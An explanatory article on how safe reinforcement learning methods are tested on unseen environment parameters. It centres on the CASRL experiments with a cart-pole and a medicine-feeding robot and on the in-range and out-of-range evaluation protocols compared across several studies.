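# Testing adaptation to unseen environment parameters in safe reinforcement learning

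## What does it mean to test a safe learner on unseen environment parameters?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the program must keep to, for example on the force in a robot's joints or on its distance from a person. Most safe reinforcement learning methods assume that the environment stays as it was in training, as Tomashevskiy (2026) notes in the survey *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*. Outside the laboratory, the load may be heavier than in the simulator, the floor more slippery, or the patient quicker to turn his head. Researchers describe such conditions with environment parameters, which are numbers that determine how the environment behaves, such as a mass, a length, or a coefficient of friction.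 A test on unseen parameters sets these numbers to values that the learner did not train on, then measures how well the learner does its task and how often it breaks its limits.

### A cart, a pole and a rail

A cart runs along a straight rail and carries a hinged pole, which the learner has to keep upright by pushing the cart back and forth. *SMARLA* (2023), a work on monitoring trained learners for danger, uses the common version of this problem. The state, which describes the situation at one moment, consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action is the push, and the reward is +1 for every time step the pole stays upright. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. It ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 200 steps have passed.

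*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a rule that sets the probability of taking each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

That objective makes no distinction between a pole that falls and a cart that shoots off the end of its rail. Both end the episode, and both cost the learner its future reward. Yet the second may break something, which is why *SMARLA* counts the episode as unsafe however much reward came before. The usual way to write this difference down is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a second signal, the cost, which might be 1 at each step where the cart is outside its permitted stretch of rail and 0 everywhere else. *Conditional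 Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form, in which R is the total reward of an episode, C its total cost and κ the cost limit:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ κ

Safety constraints can take several forms. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) allows several constraints at once, each with its own limit. Its cart-pole task constrains the cart's position, the cart's acceleration, and the speed of the pole when it is nearly upright. The cost may be a total, a discounted total or an average per step. It also matters whether the episode ends when the learner violates a constraint. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the cart has to stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the episode continues out to 2.4 units, so a learner can violate the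 constraint more than once in an episode.

The E in the constraint stands for an expected value, so the constraint limits only the average cost per episode. Suppose the limit is 5 bad steps per episode. A policy that leaves the safe region for 5 steps in every episode meets it, and so does a policy that stays safe in nine episodes out of ten and spends 50 steps out of bounds in the tenth. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this formulation with one that requires the whole episode to stay in the safe region with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number the designer chooses. By that standard, the first policy fails in every episode and the second in one out of ten. A tight enough cost limit implies the probabilistic version. For example, if every bad step costs 1 and the expected total is at most 0.1, then at most one episode in ten can contain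 a bad step. The probabilistic version does not imply the cost limit, so two studies that both report a satisfied constraint may have shown different things.

### A pole of unknown length

So far the pole has had one length. In the decision process, that length affects only the transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of the next state s′ after action a in state s. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) adds a parameter φ that the learner does not observe, so the function becomes T(s′ | s, a, φ). The value of φ is drawn at random from a distribution at the start of each task and stays fixed until the next task begins. In the paper's example, the length of a bat does not change during a swing. This problem is easier than problems with hidden information usually are, because φ stays fixed while the learner estimates it, and once φ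 is known the problem becomes an ordinary decision process.

In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) add a cost signal to this and obtain the constrained hidden-parameter process, the formal object behind most of the tests. They limit the average cost per step for a given value of φ. A limit on the average over all values would let through a learner that stays safely on the rail with nine pole lengths but regularly runs off it with the tenth.

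Research on generalisation uses contextual decision processes. As *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, the "context" is the seed, label or list of parameters that picks out one environment from a family, and it can alter the reward and the starting state as well as the physics. The C in CMDP stands for "contextual" in this research but "constrained" in safe reinforcement learning. Many papers on adaptation instead use "context" for the interaction history, meaning the states, actions and outcomes so far.

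That record is what makes a hidden parameter discoverable. *Balancing a Stick with Eyes Shut* (2023) gives the equation for a light pole with its weight at the tip and a small tilt θ, in radians:

(acceleration of the cart) + L × (angular acceleration of the pole) = g × θ

Here L is the length and g is gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Solving for L gives L = (g × θ − the cart's acceleration) / the pole's angular acceleration. Take a tilt of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, on a cart that rolls at constant speed. A 1-metre pole then tips with an angular acceleration of 0.98 radians per second squared, and a 30-centimetre pole with about 3.3. A learner with perfect sensors could work out the length in a couple of time steps. Noisy sensors make this slower, and the learner holds something more like a probability distribution over lengths, which narrows as it collects more measurements. *Ada-Diffuser*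 (2026) describes this distribution as a belief built from the interaction history. According to Beck and colleagues, the best policy for a problem of this type has to depend on the history itself or on an adequate summary of it, such as the belief.

### Why safety and adaptation belong in one test

The length of the pole matters a good deal to what a cart-pole learner should do when the cart has to stay on a limited stretch of rail. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris say the length makes no difference in their own cart-pole task, where the learner should push left if the pole is falling left and right if it is falling right. But their task ended only when the pole fell or time ran out, so the rail played no part in it.

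To bring a leaning pole upright, the cart has to get underneath its tip. The tip starts a distance of L × θ to one side and keeps moving outwards while the cart catches up, so the cart must travel at least L × θ. At a tilt of 0.1 radians, this is 3 centimetres for the short pole and 10 for the long one. If the cart is at rest 5 centimetres from the edge of its permitted stretch and the pole leans outwards at that tilt, a hard enough push may still save the short pole, but the long one will fall unless the cart crosses the edge. The push that brought the cart there was therefore acceptable with the short pole but a mistake with the long one, although all four state numbers were the same. *Complexity of human response delay in intermittent control* (2018) reports that the stick's length also sets how far the cart has to move when people balance a virtual stick with a computer mouse.

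Caution about long poles does not automatically carry over to short ones, or the reverse. Long poles need room, whereas short poles fall faster and need quicker reactions. The natural time scale of a pole is the square root of L/g, which is about 0.17 seconds at 30 centimetres and 0.32 seconds at 1 metre. A reaction delay of 0.05 seconds therefore uses up more than a quarter of the short pole's time scale but only about a sixth of the long pole's. *Bifurcation Analysis of Systems with Delays* (2020) likewise treats a shorter pendulum as equivalent to a longer delay.

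*Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calls safety and adaptability "entangled" because a change in the environment moves the boundary of the safe region. Its practical example is a robot arm that brings medicine to a patient's mouth and must not touch the patient, whose movements differ from one episode to the next. A path that avoids a still head may hit one that is moving forward. The same problem arises when a controller starts from a slightly wrong description of its machine, because any safety margin calculated from that description is for a different machine. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (2024) sets up such a case, with a pole estimated at 0.5 metres and 0.1 kilograms that is actually 0.6 metres and 0.3 kilograms.

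When the pole stands exactly upright on a cart at rest, every term in the equation for the length except L is zero, so the length could be anything. To learn it, the learner has to push the cart or let the pole tilt, which uses up some of its safety margin before it knows how large that margin is. A test that counted violations only after a period of free practice would miss this. Such periods are common in research on fast adaptation, where, as Beck and colleagues describe, the first few episodes may not count towards the score and learners come to take more risks in them. Tomashevskiy requires performance to recover quickly after a change and the constraints to hold during the recovery. Counting violations alone would not be enough, because a cart that never moves stays on its rail but lets the pole fall over.

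### The three ranges

A full test uses up to three sets of parameter values. The pre-training range holds the values used in the first phase, usually in a simulator, where a violation harms nobody. This range may be a single nominal value, the simulator's default. The adaptation range holds the values used in the second phase, when the learner has to adjust and violations count. Chen and colleagues, for instance, pre-trained with a single pole length and adapted over a range of lengths. The experimenters measure final scores on the test range, which may differ from the adaptation range. Many tests also draw new values at the start of each episode and hold them until it ends (per-episode resampling), so the learner has only that episode to learn about a particular pole.

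The division into phases matches how engineers hope to use these systems. Learning from scratch on a real machine takes too many trials and does too much damage, so engineers train in simulation and transfer the result to the robot. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats this transfer as a case of the same formal problem, with simulated contexts for training and real ones for testing. It adds that the learner can be given the parameter values in simulation, but they are normally unavailable on the robot.

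An unseen parameter value can lie inside or outside the range used in training. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines interpolation as testing on values within the limits of the training set and extrapolation as testing outside them. When a learner is trained in two phases, the distinction depends on which phase's limits are used. If pre-training covered poles of 0.4 to 0.8 metres and adaptation covered 0.3 to 1.0, a pole of 0.9 metres is outside the first range but inside the second, so a good score on it is little evidence that the finished learner can extrapolate. With two or more parameters, there is also an intermediate case, in which each value is familiar but the combination is new. For example, a learner may have trained on long light poles and short heavy ones but never on a long heavy one.

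### Robustness, adaptability and the methods behind them

A learner can cope with an unfamiliar pole through robustness or adaptability. Robustness means staying safe and effective across parameter values without changing behaviour to suit each one. Adaptability means improving by changing behaviour in response to evidence about the current value. A robust cart-pole policy might keep the cart near the centre at all times, which leaves room for a long pole but wastes some of the rail with a short one. An adaptive policy would estimate from the pole's first few swings how much of the rail it can safely use.

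A fixed policy that reads only the current state cannot adapt, because the same four state values always lead to the same push (or the same probabilities of pushes). It will still push differently with a short pole, because the short pole moves through different states, but this is ordinary feedback. A policy with access to the interaction history can adapt but may not, so a good average score over many pole lengths does not show whether a learner is adapting or only robust. Formal definitions of robustness also vary in strictness. In the robust decision process described by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, the policy must do as well as possible under the worst transition function in a given set, and they note that the solutions tend to be overly conservative.

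Domain randomisation, one of four families of method that recur in the experiments, trains one policy on many randomly drawn parameter values, in the hope that the real value will fall among them. If the policy has memory, it may learn to adapt during an episode; otherwise it can only be robust.

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it can learn a new task from little experience. Beck and colleagues say this requires much more training data and may weaken performance on tasks unlike those in training.

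In model-based planning, the learner predicts the next states for many candidate action sequences, carries out the first action of the best one, and then plans again. Chen and colleagues base the predictions on the history of the current episode and heavily penalise sequences that risk leaving the safe region.

A safety filter, or shield, checks each proposed action and replaces any that it predicts to be unsafe. The shield of Kwon and colleagues updates its predictions as evidence about the hidden parameter comes in. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues caution that a learner behind such a "watchdog" should still take the constraints into account, or it may come to rely on the watchdog to enforce them.

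## How does a test with separate pre-training and adaptation ranges run?

In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested CASRL (context-aware safe reinforcement learning) with completely separate pre-training and adaptation phases. They kept the physics fixed during pre-training, then changed it at the start of every adaptation episode and counted safety violations. They used two simulated tasks, a cart-pole and a robot arm that gives medicine to a patient.

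### The tasks and their ranges

This cart-pole task is harder than plain balancing because the pole starts out hanging down, and the learner has to swing it up and hold it upright over the centre of the rail. The task comes from *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variable Gaussian Processes*, by Sæmundsson, Hofmann and Deisenroth (2018). Chen and colleagues added a safety limit that requires the pole's angle to stay between −10 and 225 degrees, where 0 is upright and 180 is hanging down. The learner may swing the pole back by up to 45 degrees to gain momentum, but then has to bring it up on the other side and stop it no more than 10 degrees past the top.

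The reward at each step is exp(−d²/L²), where L is the pole's length and d is the distance from its tip to the target position. The reward is 1 when the tip is at the target.

In the feeding task, the state has 23 numbers, including the positions of the robot's joints, the spoon and the patient's head, and the action has 7. The reward falls as the spoon gets farther from its target and as the arm uses more effort. The robot also receives a large bonus for delivering the medicine and a large penalty for spilling it. Under the safety limit, the robot must not touch the patient, whose head moves forwards or backwards and rotates about three axes.

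Chen and colleagues gave each parameter one value for pre-training and a range for adaptation:

| Task | Parameter | Pre-training value | Adaptation range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Pole length | 0.6 m | 0.2 to 1.0 m |
| Cart-pole | Pole mass | 0.6 kg | 0.2 to 1.0 kg |
| Cart-pole | Cart mass | 0.6 kg | 0.2 to 1.0 kg |
| Feeding robot | Forward speed of the head | 0 | −1.0 to 1.0 °/s |
| Feeding robot | Speed of each of the three head rotations | 0 | −2.0 to 2.0 °/s |

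All the adaptation values come from uniform distributions, written U[0.2, 1.0] for the pole length, so every value in the range is equally likely. (The paper gives the forward speed in degrees per second as well, although it describes a movement towards the robot, so the physical size of that movement is unclear.)

Chen and colleagues switched the safety constraints off during pre-training because the learner needed data from unsafe states to predict them later. They switched the constraints on for the adaptation phase and drew new parameter values for every episode, without giving the learner those values.

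### One adaptation episode

An episode of the adaptation phase runs as follows for the cart-pole:

1. The simulator draws a pole length, a pole mass and a cart mass, for example 0.9 metres, 0.3 kilograms and 0.8 kilograms.
2. CASRL empties its interaction history, because the previous episode had a different pole.
3. At each time step, it uses the history so far to estimate how this cart-pole differs from the one in pre-training. At the first step there is no history, so it starts from a general expectation.
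4. It plans with that estimate and picks the sequence of pushes with the best score after penalties for predicted violations.
5. It carries out the first push, adds the result to the history, and returns to step 3.
6. After the episode, it stores the whole history in a memory of past episodes and retrains its prediction network on that memory.

CASRL therefore adjusts in two ways. Within an episode, the network's weights stay fixed and only the history grows, so any change in how it handles this particular pole comes from steps 3 to 5. Between episodes, step 6 updates the weights, which is ordinary learning from more data. A curve of violations falling during the adaptation phase reflects both kinds of adjustment.

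### A prior model and a learned correction

CASRL predicts the next state as a sum of two parts:

next state = h(s, a) + g(s, a, H)

The prior model h comes from pre-training and takes only the current state s and action a as input. Chen and colleagues note that engineers could also derive h from the laws of mechanics. The disturbance model g predicts h's error from s, a and H, the interaction history of the current episode.

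The equation for a light, nearly upright pole shows roughly what g has to learn. With a tilt of 0.1 radians and a cart at constant speed, the angular acceleration is 0.98/L. CASRL's cart-pole runs at 20 steps per second, so in one step the nominal 0.6-metre pole gains about 0.08 radians per second, a 1-metre pole about 0.05, and a 0.2-metre pole about 0.25. For the angular velocity, g should therefore output about −0.03 for the longest pole and +0.16 for the shortest. Both differ from the nominal length by 0.4 metres, but the shortest pole needs a correction about five times as large.

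With this split, g does not have to learn mechanics from scratch in the phase where violations count. CASRL can also make plausible plans in its first adaptation episode, when g has still learned almost nothing.

For g, Chen and colleagues chose an attentive neural process, a type of network that Kim, Mnih and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Attentive Neural Processes*. A neural process learns a family of functions from inputs to outputs, instead of the single function an ordinary network learns, and infers from a few examples which one applies. In the cart-pole task, each combination of pole length, pole mass and cart mass gives one function, and the examples are the transitions recorded so far in the episode.

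The network converts every recorded transition into a list of numbers. A self-attention layer compares these lists and adjusts each in the light of the others, which helps when, for instance, many transitions are near-duplicates. The network then averages them into a summary of fixed length. From the summary it computes a probability distribution over z, a vector that stands for whatever distinguishes this episode's physics from others. Chen and colleagues gave z eight dimensions. Nobody tells the network that some of them should represent length or mass, but an accurate model has to store that information in some form. The prediction is an average over the possible values of z:

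g(y | x, H) = ∫ p(y | x, z) q(z | H) dz

Here x is the current state and action, y is the predicted correction, and q(z | H) is the distribution over z given the history. If the history fits several pole lengths, q is wide, so the predictions spread out and the planner can account for that spread.

The network averages over the transitions, so their order makes no difference. This suits a parameter that stays fixed for a whole episode, since the first swing carries as much information about the pole as the latest one. It would work much less well if the pole changed length halfway through, because the old swings would keep pulling the average towards the old length.

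To train the network, CASRL takes transitions that share the same physics and divides them at random into a context set, which plays the part of the history, and a target set, whose outcomes the network must predict. Training maximises a lower bound on the probability of the correct predictions:

E[log p(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | targets) ‖ q(z | context))

The first term measures accuracy on the targets, averaged over values of z drawn from q(z | targets). The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution over z based on the targets and the one based on the context alone. Penalising this divergence trains the network to infer similar physics from different samples of the same episode.

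Unsafe transitions are rare, so a random training sample would contain few of them. Chen and colleagues therefore put the unsafe transitions in the target set first and filled the rest with safe ones. In the feeding task, this lowered the prediction error in unsafe states without changing it in safe states.

Kim and colleagues point out that a neural process has to train on many functions from the family it is meant to cover. Pre-training in this experiment used only one function, with all three cart-pole parameters set to 0.6, so CASRL can learn how the physics varies only from the adaptation episodes.

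### Planning under constraints

CASRL plans 20 steps ahead, which is 1 second for the cart-pole and 2 seconds for the feeding robot. For each candidate action sequence A, it samples a number of possible futures from h and g, and computes:

score(A) = Σ [r(s, a) − λ × (number of limits broken)]

The sum runs over the steps of the plan, r is the reward, and λ is the penalty for each broken limit. At every step, the planner checks three limits:

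- The states predicted by the full model, h plus g, must not leave the safe set with a probability above δ.
- The states predicted by the prior model h alone must meet the same condition.
- The action itself must be in the set of allowed actions.

Chen and colleagues set λ to at least the largest possible reward times the number of steps. For the cart-pole, this is 1 × 20 = 20, so one predicted violation cancels about as much reward as the whole plan could earn. They set δ to 0, so a plan incurs the penalty if any of its sampled futures leaves the safe set.

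The planner can only check the futures it samples, so setting δ to 0 does not guarantee safety. Suppose a plan has a 5 per cent chance of leaving the safe set and the planner draws 20 futures. The chance that all 20 stay safe is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, and in that case the plan passes without a penalty. The sampled futures also come from a learned model, which may be wrong about this pole.

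To choose among the plans, CASRL uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst share α of the outcomes:

CVaR(A) = E[score(A) | score(A) ≤ ν]

where ν is the score that marks off the worst share α. Suppose one plan scores 12 in all ten sampled futures, while another scores 15 in eight of them and 2 in the other two. The second has the higher average, at 12.4. With α at 20 per cent, its CVaR is only 2, so the planner picks the first. As the formula stands, the penalties for unsafe states are the same in all the futures of a plan, because they depend on a probability taken across those futures. CVaR therefore makes the planner cautious about losing reward, while its caution about safety comes mainly from setting δ to 0.

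CASRL uses the cross-entropy method to search for good sequences without trying every one. The method draws a batch of sequences, picks the best, and draws the next batch from near those.

Chen and colleagues call the second limit the prior safety constraint. Early in the adaptation phase, g has little data and may predict that a dangerous plan is safe. The prior model has already been trained on thousands of ordinary and unsafe moments with the nominal 0.6-metre pole, so its predictions are at least sensible for that pole. A plan must be predicted safe for both the nominal pole and the pole that g has inferred. This can rule out plans that would have been fine for the actual pole, and it doesn't protect against a plan that is safe for the nominal pole but dangerous for the actual one if g's predictions don't yet reflect the difference.

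The cart-pole planner scores imagined states with a reward formula that includes the length of the pole. Chen and colleagues do not explain whether it uses the true length, which would give it access to one of the hidden parameters, or another value such as the nominal 0.6 metres.

### The methods it competed with

Chen and colleagues compared CASRL with three existing methods by running each method through the same pre-training and adaptation phases with 10 random seeds. A seed fixes the random numbers in a run, so 10 seeds give 10 independent repetitions.

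Projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO) learns a policy without predicting future states. After each update, it moves the policy to the nearest one that satisfies the constraints. PCPO needs far more data than the other methods, so Chen and colleagues plotted only its best average performance after it had finished learning.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling (PETS). PETS trains several networks, five in the original work, to predict the next state from the current state and action. Their predictions differ more where data are scarce, so the spread indicates how far the planner can rely on them. CASRL adopted much of the PETS planner, including the sampled futures and the cross-entropy method. However, PETS has no access to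 the interaction history, and Chua and colleagues assume that the true dynamics do not change over time.

The third method applies model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) to the prediction network, in the version of Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. It searches for starting weights w from which one small correction is enough to fit new conditions. At each step of an episode, the method looks back over the last few time steps and computes

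w′ = w − η × (gradient of the prediction error over those steps)

where η is the size of the correction. It then plans with the corrected weights w′. MAML thus retrains its network all the time, whereas CASRL leaves its weights alone during an episode and only updates its distribution over z.

The design may have put MAML at a disadvantage. Nagabandi and colleagues state that meta-learning assumes the training tasks and the new tasks come from the same distribution, and they trained on many conditions, such as different slopes or different disabled joints. A simulator with a single pole length offers little practice in adapting to other lengths. The training still has some variety, because Nagabandi and colleagues treat every short stretch of an episode as a separate task. MAML could also keep learning in the adaptation phase. But pre-training on a range of lengths would probably have given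 it a better start, and the experiment does not show how much of CASRL's advantage would then have remained.

The fourth comparison was CASRL itself without the prior safety constraint.

### What Chen and colleagues found

Chen and colleagues measured the return and the violation rate, which they define as the share of time steps in an episode at which the learner breaks a safety constraint. They report the results in curves, heatmaps and text, without a table of scores, so the findings are mostly about which method did better.

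PETS took the lead early in the adaptation phase in most cases and then stopped improving. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its inability to adapt, which is plausible given how PETS works. Chua and colleagues distinguish uncertainty caused by a lack of data, which shrinks as data accumulate, from randomness in the system itself, which does not. When PETS trains on episodes with many different poles, the same state and the same push lead to different outcomes in its training data. Without the history, PETS cannot identify the current pole, so the differences look like randomness and more data do not remove them.

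PCPO's performance was limited even after it had finished learning. CASRL achieved higher returns and fewer violations than MAML, with the largest advantage in the feeding task. Chen and colleagues offer two possible reasons. MAML retrains a large network at every step, which is sensitive to the size of the correction and can become unstable, and it does not estimate how uncertain its predictions are. Both reasons are reasonable, but the experiment did not separate their effects. Separating them would have required, for example, a version of CASRL that makes the same inferences but ignores its uncertainty.

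The prior safety constraint lowered the violation rate significantly, especially early on, with little loss of return. Removing pre-training made CASRL clearly worse, and affected it more than MAML. This second result is harder to interpret because CASRL uses the prior model both as the base to which g adds a correction and as the source of the prior safety constraint. Removing pre-training takes away both, while the comparison without the prior constraint isolates only the effect of the constraint.

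In the feeding task, the violation rate jumped early in training for both CASRL and MAML, because the robot has to learn to control its arm before it can get close enough to the patient to touch him. The low rate before the jump came from poor arm control, so the first few episodes of the safety curve are misleading on their own.

After the adaptation phase, Chen and colleagues tested the finished learners across the whole adaptation range. In the cart-pole task, most violations occurred at the corners of the range, where several parameters are extreme at once. They explain that the physics there differs most from that at the centre. However, by the calculation for the light pole, the corners do not all differ from the centre equally, since a very short pole differs much more from the nominal one than a very long pole does. In the feeding task, most violations occurred when the patient's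 head moved forward fast, which brings it closer to the robot. The prior safety constraint could not have helped much in those cases, because the prior model was trained only on a patient who held still.

Some of the variation in return across the cart-pole range comes from the scoring formula, which divides the distance to the goal by the length of the pole. The same error therefore lowers the return more when the pole is short. A perfectly upright pole 20 centimetres off-centre scores 0.96 per step if it is 1 metre long and 0.37 if it is 20 centimetres long. A low return on short poles is thus weak evidence that the learner controls them badly. The violation rate does not have this problem, because the angle limits are the same for every length.

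### How new were the values?

Chen and colleagues conclude that CASRL adapts fast "in unseen environments". The test environments were unseen during pre-training, when every parameter had a single value, but not during adaptation, which used the same range as the final test. By then, CASRL had trained for many episodes on poles between 20 centimetres and 1 metre long, so the final scores measure interpolation.

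The values were new only at the start of the adaptation phase, when PETS, which cannot adapt within an episode, was usually ahead. CASRL's advantage appeared once its disturbance model had trained on enough episodes from the range, as expected of a neural process, which must train on many examples of a family of functions before it can identify a new member. The experiment therefore supports the claim that CASRL, after training on a range of conditions, can handle a new draw from the same range better than the other methods. This is a narrower claim than the phrase "unseen environments" suggests.

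Sæmundsson and colleagues had used different values for training and testing when they introduced the cart-pole task three years earlier. They trained on six combinations, with pole masses of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 kilograms and lengths of 0.6 and 0.8 metres. They tested on four others, with masses of 0.7 and 0.9 kilograms and lengths of 0.5 and 0.7 metres. One of these, a 0.5-metre pole with a mass of 0.9 kilograms, was outside the training range in both mass and length. Their learner needed an average of 4.3 attempts to master it, compared with 2.7 across all four test combinations.

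They also reported first attempts separately, before the learner had retrained on any of the test poles. Their method, which infers a hidden description of each system much as CASRL does, solved 35 per cent of the test tasks at the first attempt. A comparison model trained on the same six systems without this inference solved 38 per cent, a difference within the margins of error. The inference helped in later attempts. This resembles the early lead of PETS, and it shows why a test should report results from the first attempt with new values separately from later results.

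Later studies do more to separate familiar from unfamiliar conditions. Kwon and colleagues vary the gravity, mass, inertia, damping and friction of a simulated robot's environment from episode to episode, and include a test outside the training distribution. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) reports collisions in simulated driving separately for degrees of change that occurred in training and those that did not.

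The test was also easier because the nominal values lie at the centre of the adaptation ranges. The pre-training pole length of 0.6 metres is halfway between 0.2 and 1.0, and a motionless head is halfway between the fastest movements in opposite directions. Pole lengths in the adaptation range differ from 0.6 metres by 20 centimetres on average and by 40 at most. If the simulator had been set to 0.2 metres, the average difference would have been 40 centimetres and the largest 80. A prior model from the centre of the range is about as good as a single prior model can be, and CASRL uses it for both its predictions and its extra safety check. Engineers who simulate a real machine cannot count on having a central nominal value. If they leave out friction, for example, every real machine will have more friction than the simulator, and the nominal value will lie at the edge of the real range. Chen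 and colleagues did not test such a case, so the benefit they found from pre-training and from the prior constraint may be smaller when the nominal value is off-centre.

The settings of CASRL may also fit this range particularly well, because Chen and colleagues tuned them by hand and describe no separate range for tuning. The public code, *CASRL* by baimingc, has one script for each task and keeps the parameters in separate configuration files, so other researchers could rerun the experiment with a nominal value at the edge or with a separate test range.

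Chen and colleagues assume that the learner knows from the start which states and actions are safe, and that only the physics is hidden. This is a mild assumption in the cart-pole task, because the limit is a fixed range of angles and the learner observes the angle directly. It would be less realistic for a patient with a sore neck, who needs more distance than others. The learner would then have to find out where the limit is as well as how the patient moves. Tomashevskiy's driving system partly relaxes this assumption. It receives only the general goal of avoiding collisions and learns to predict a clearance, which is the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a safe distance that grows with speed.

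Tomashevskiy also notes that CASRL infers the current conditions but does not forecast how they will change. Forecasting could not have helped in Chen and colleagues' experiment, because each episode's values, such as the length of the pole, were independent of those in earlier episodes.

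## Which values count as unseen, and how often should they change?

Chen and colleagues placed their adaptation range around a single pre-training value and drew new values independently for every episode. Other researchers test only on values outside those used in training, keep one task for dozens of episodes, or let conditions persist or follow a pattern over time. These setups test different skills, so two learners that both do well on "unseen" parameters may have different abilities.

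### Where the test values lie

If a learner trains on poles of 0.4 to 0.8 metres and is tested on poles of 0.2 to 1.0 metres, half of the test poles have familiar lengths. A learner that balances every familiar pole and drops every unfamiliar one would have the same 50% success rate as a learner that balances half the poles of each kind. To distinguish the two, the experimenter has to report results for familiar and unfamiliar lengths separately, or test only on lengths below 0.4 and above 0.8 metres.

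*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a benchmark as an environment plus an evaluation protocol, which consists of a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. The same simulated cart-pole can therefore support an easy test or a hard one, so readers can tell little about what a learner has achieved from the environment's name alone. The survey also advises against testing on a single context, because researchers may end up with a method that works in that context but fails in similar ones.

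In some environments the experimenter sets each parameter directly, while in others the experimenter picks only a random seed, from which the program generates everything else. The survey found seeds in 21 of 55 environments, some of which also offer direct control. With seeds alone, the experimenter can keep the training and test environments separate but can't tell whether a test environment is inside or outside the training range. Only 19 of the 55 environments vary the physics, meaning how the world responds to actions, compared with 42 that vary the starting state. According to the survey, this is because rearranging objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

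### Several parameters at once

With more than one parameter, "outside the training range" becomes ambiguous. Suppose training covers the middle half of each parameter's range, and the test draws each parameter independently and uniformly from its full range. Each parameter has a 50 per cent chance of falling outside the training range. The table gives the share of test settings of each kind.

| Number of parameters | All inside | Some inside, some outside | All outside |
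|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3% | 94% | 3% |

If training covers half of each parameter's range, 75 per cent of two-parameter settings have at least one value outside the training range. With five parameters, 97 per cent have at least one value outside, but only 3 per cent have all five outside. The share of settings that count as unseen therefore depends heavily on whether the experimenter requires any parameter to be outside or all of them. Training would have to cover 87 per cent of every range for half of the five-parameter settings to have no value outside it.

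A study should say which parameters were outside the training range and by how much, so that other researchers can check and compare its claims. For example, it could report that length was up to 20 centimetres beyond the training range and that both masses were inside it.

New combinations of familiar values need the same care. Suppose an experimenter picks four values for each of five parameters and trains on the nominal setting plus every setting that differs from it in one parameter. The learner sees all 20 values in training, but only 16 of the 1,024 possible combinations. The other 1,008 each change at least two parameters at once, which the learner has never encountered.

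A setting can also be far outside the training range in several parameters and still pose a problem the learner has already solved. For a cart and pole on a frictionless rail, doubling both masses and the force of every push leaves the motion unchanged. Distance from the training range is therefore only a rough guide to how different a test is.

### Deterministic, random and extreme conditions

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard layout with three versions of each environment. It measured task success without safety constraints, but the layout works equally well with them.

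- In the deterministic version, every parameter keeps its default value.
- In the random version, the simulator draws each parameter at the start of every episode from an interval around the default.
- In the extreme version, it draws each parameter from two intervals, one just below the random interval and one just above it.

For a simulated pendulum, the default length is 1, the random interval is 0.75 to 1.25, and the extreme intervals are 0.5 to 0.75 and 1.25 to 1.5. Packer and colleagues intended the random version to represent conditions where engineers can realistically collect training data, and the extreme version to represent unusual cases that arise after deployment.

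They used six simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, swinging up a two-link pendulum, holding a single pendulum upright, and making a two-legged and a one-legged robot walk. They trained each method on each version for 15,000 episodes and tested it on all three versions for 1,000 episodes. From the success rates they calculated three scores:

- Default is the success rate after training and testing on the deterministic version.
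- Interpolation is the success rate after training and testing on the random version.
- Extrapolation combines three success rates: trained on deterministic and tested on random, trained on deterministic and tested on extreme, and trained on random and tested on extreme.

The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of the three rates, which is the cube root of their product. Rates of 90, 60 and 40 per cent give a score of 60 per cent, and a zero in any of the three gives a score of zero.

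A2C and PPO, the two ordinary methods in the comparison, have no special mechanism for handling variation. EPOpt is meant to produce robust policies by training mainly on the tenth of episodes with the lowest reward. RL² is meant to produce adaptable policies by using a network with memory that receives past states, actions and rewards. Packer and colleagues built EPOpt and RL² on top of both A2C and PPO. The table shows average success rates over the six tasks. Every method except RL² used a memoryless network.

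| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5% | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8% | 46.3% | 33.5% |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2% | 29.9% | 21.4% |

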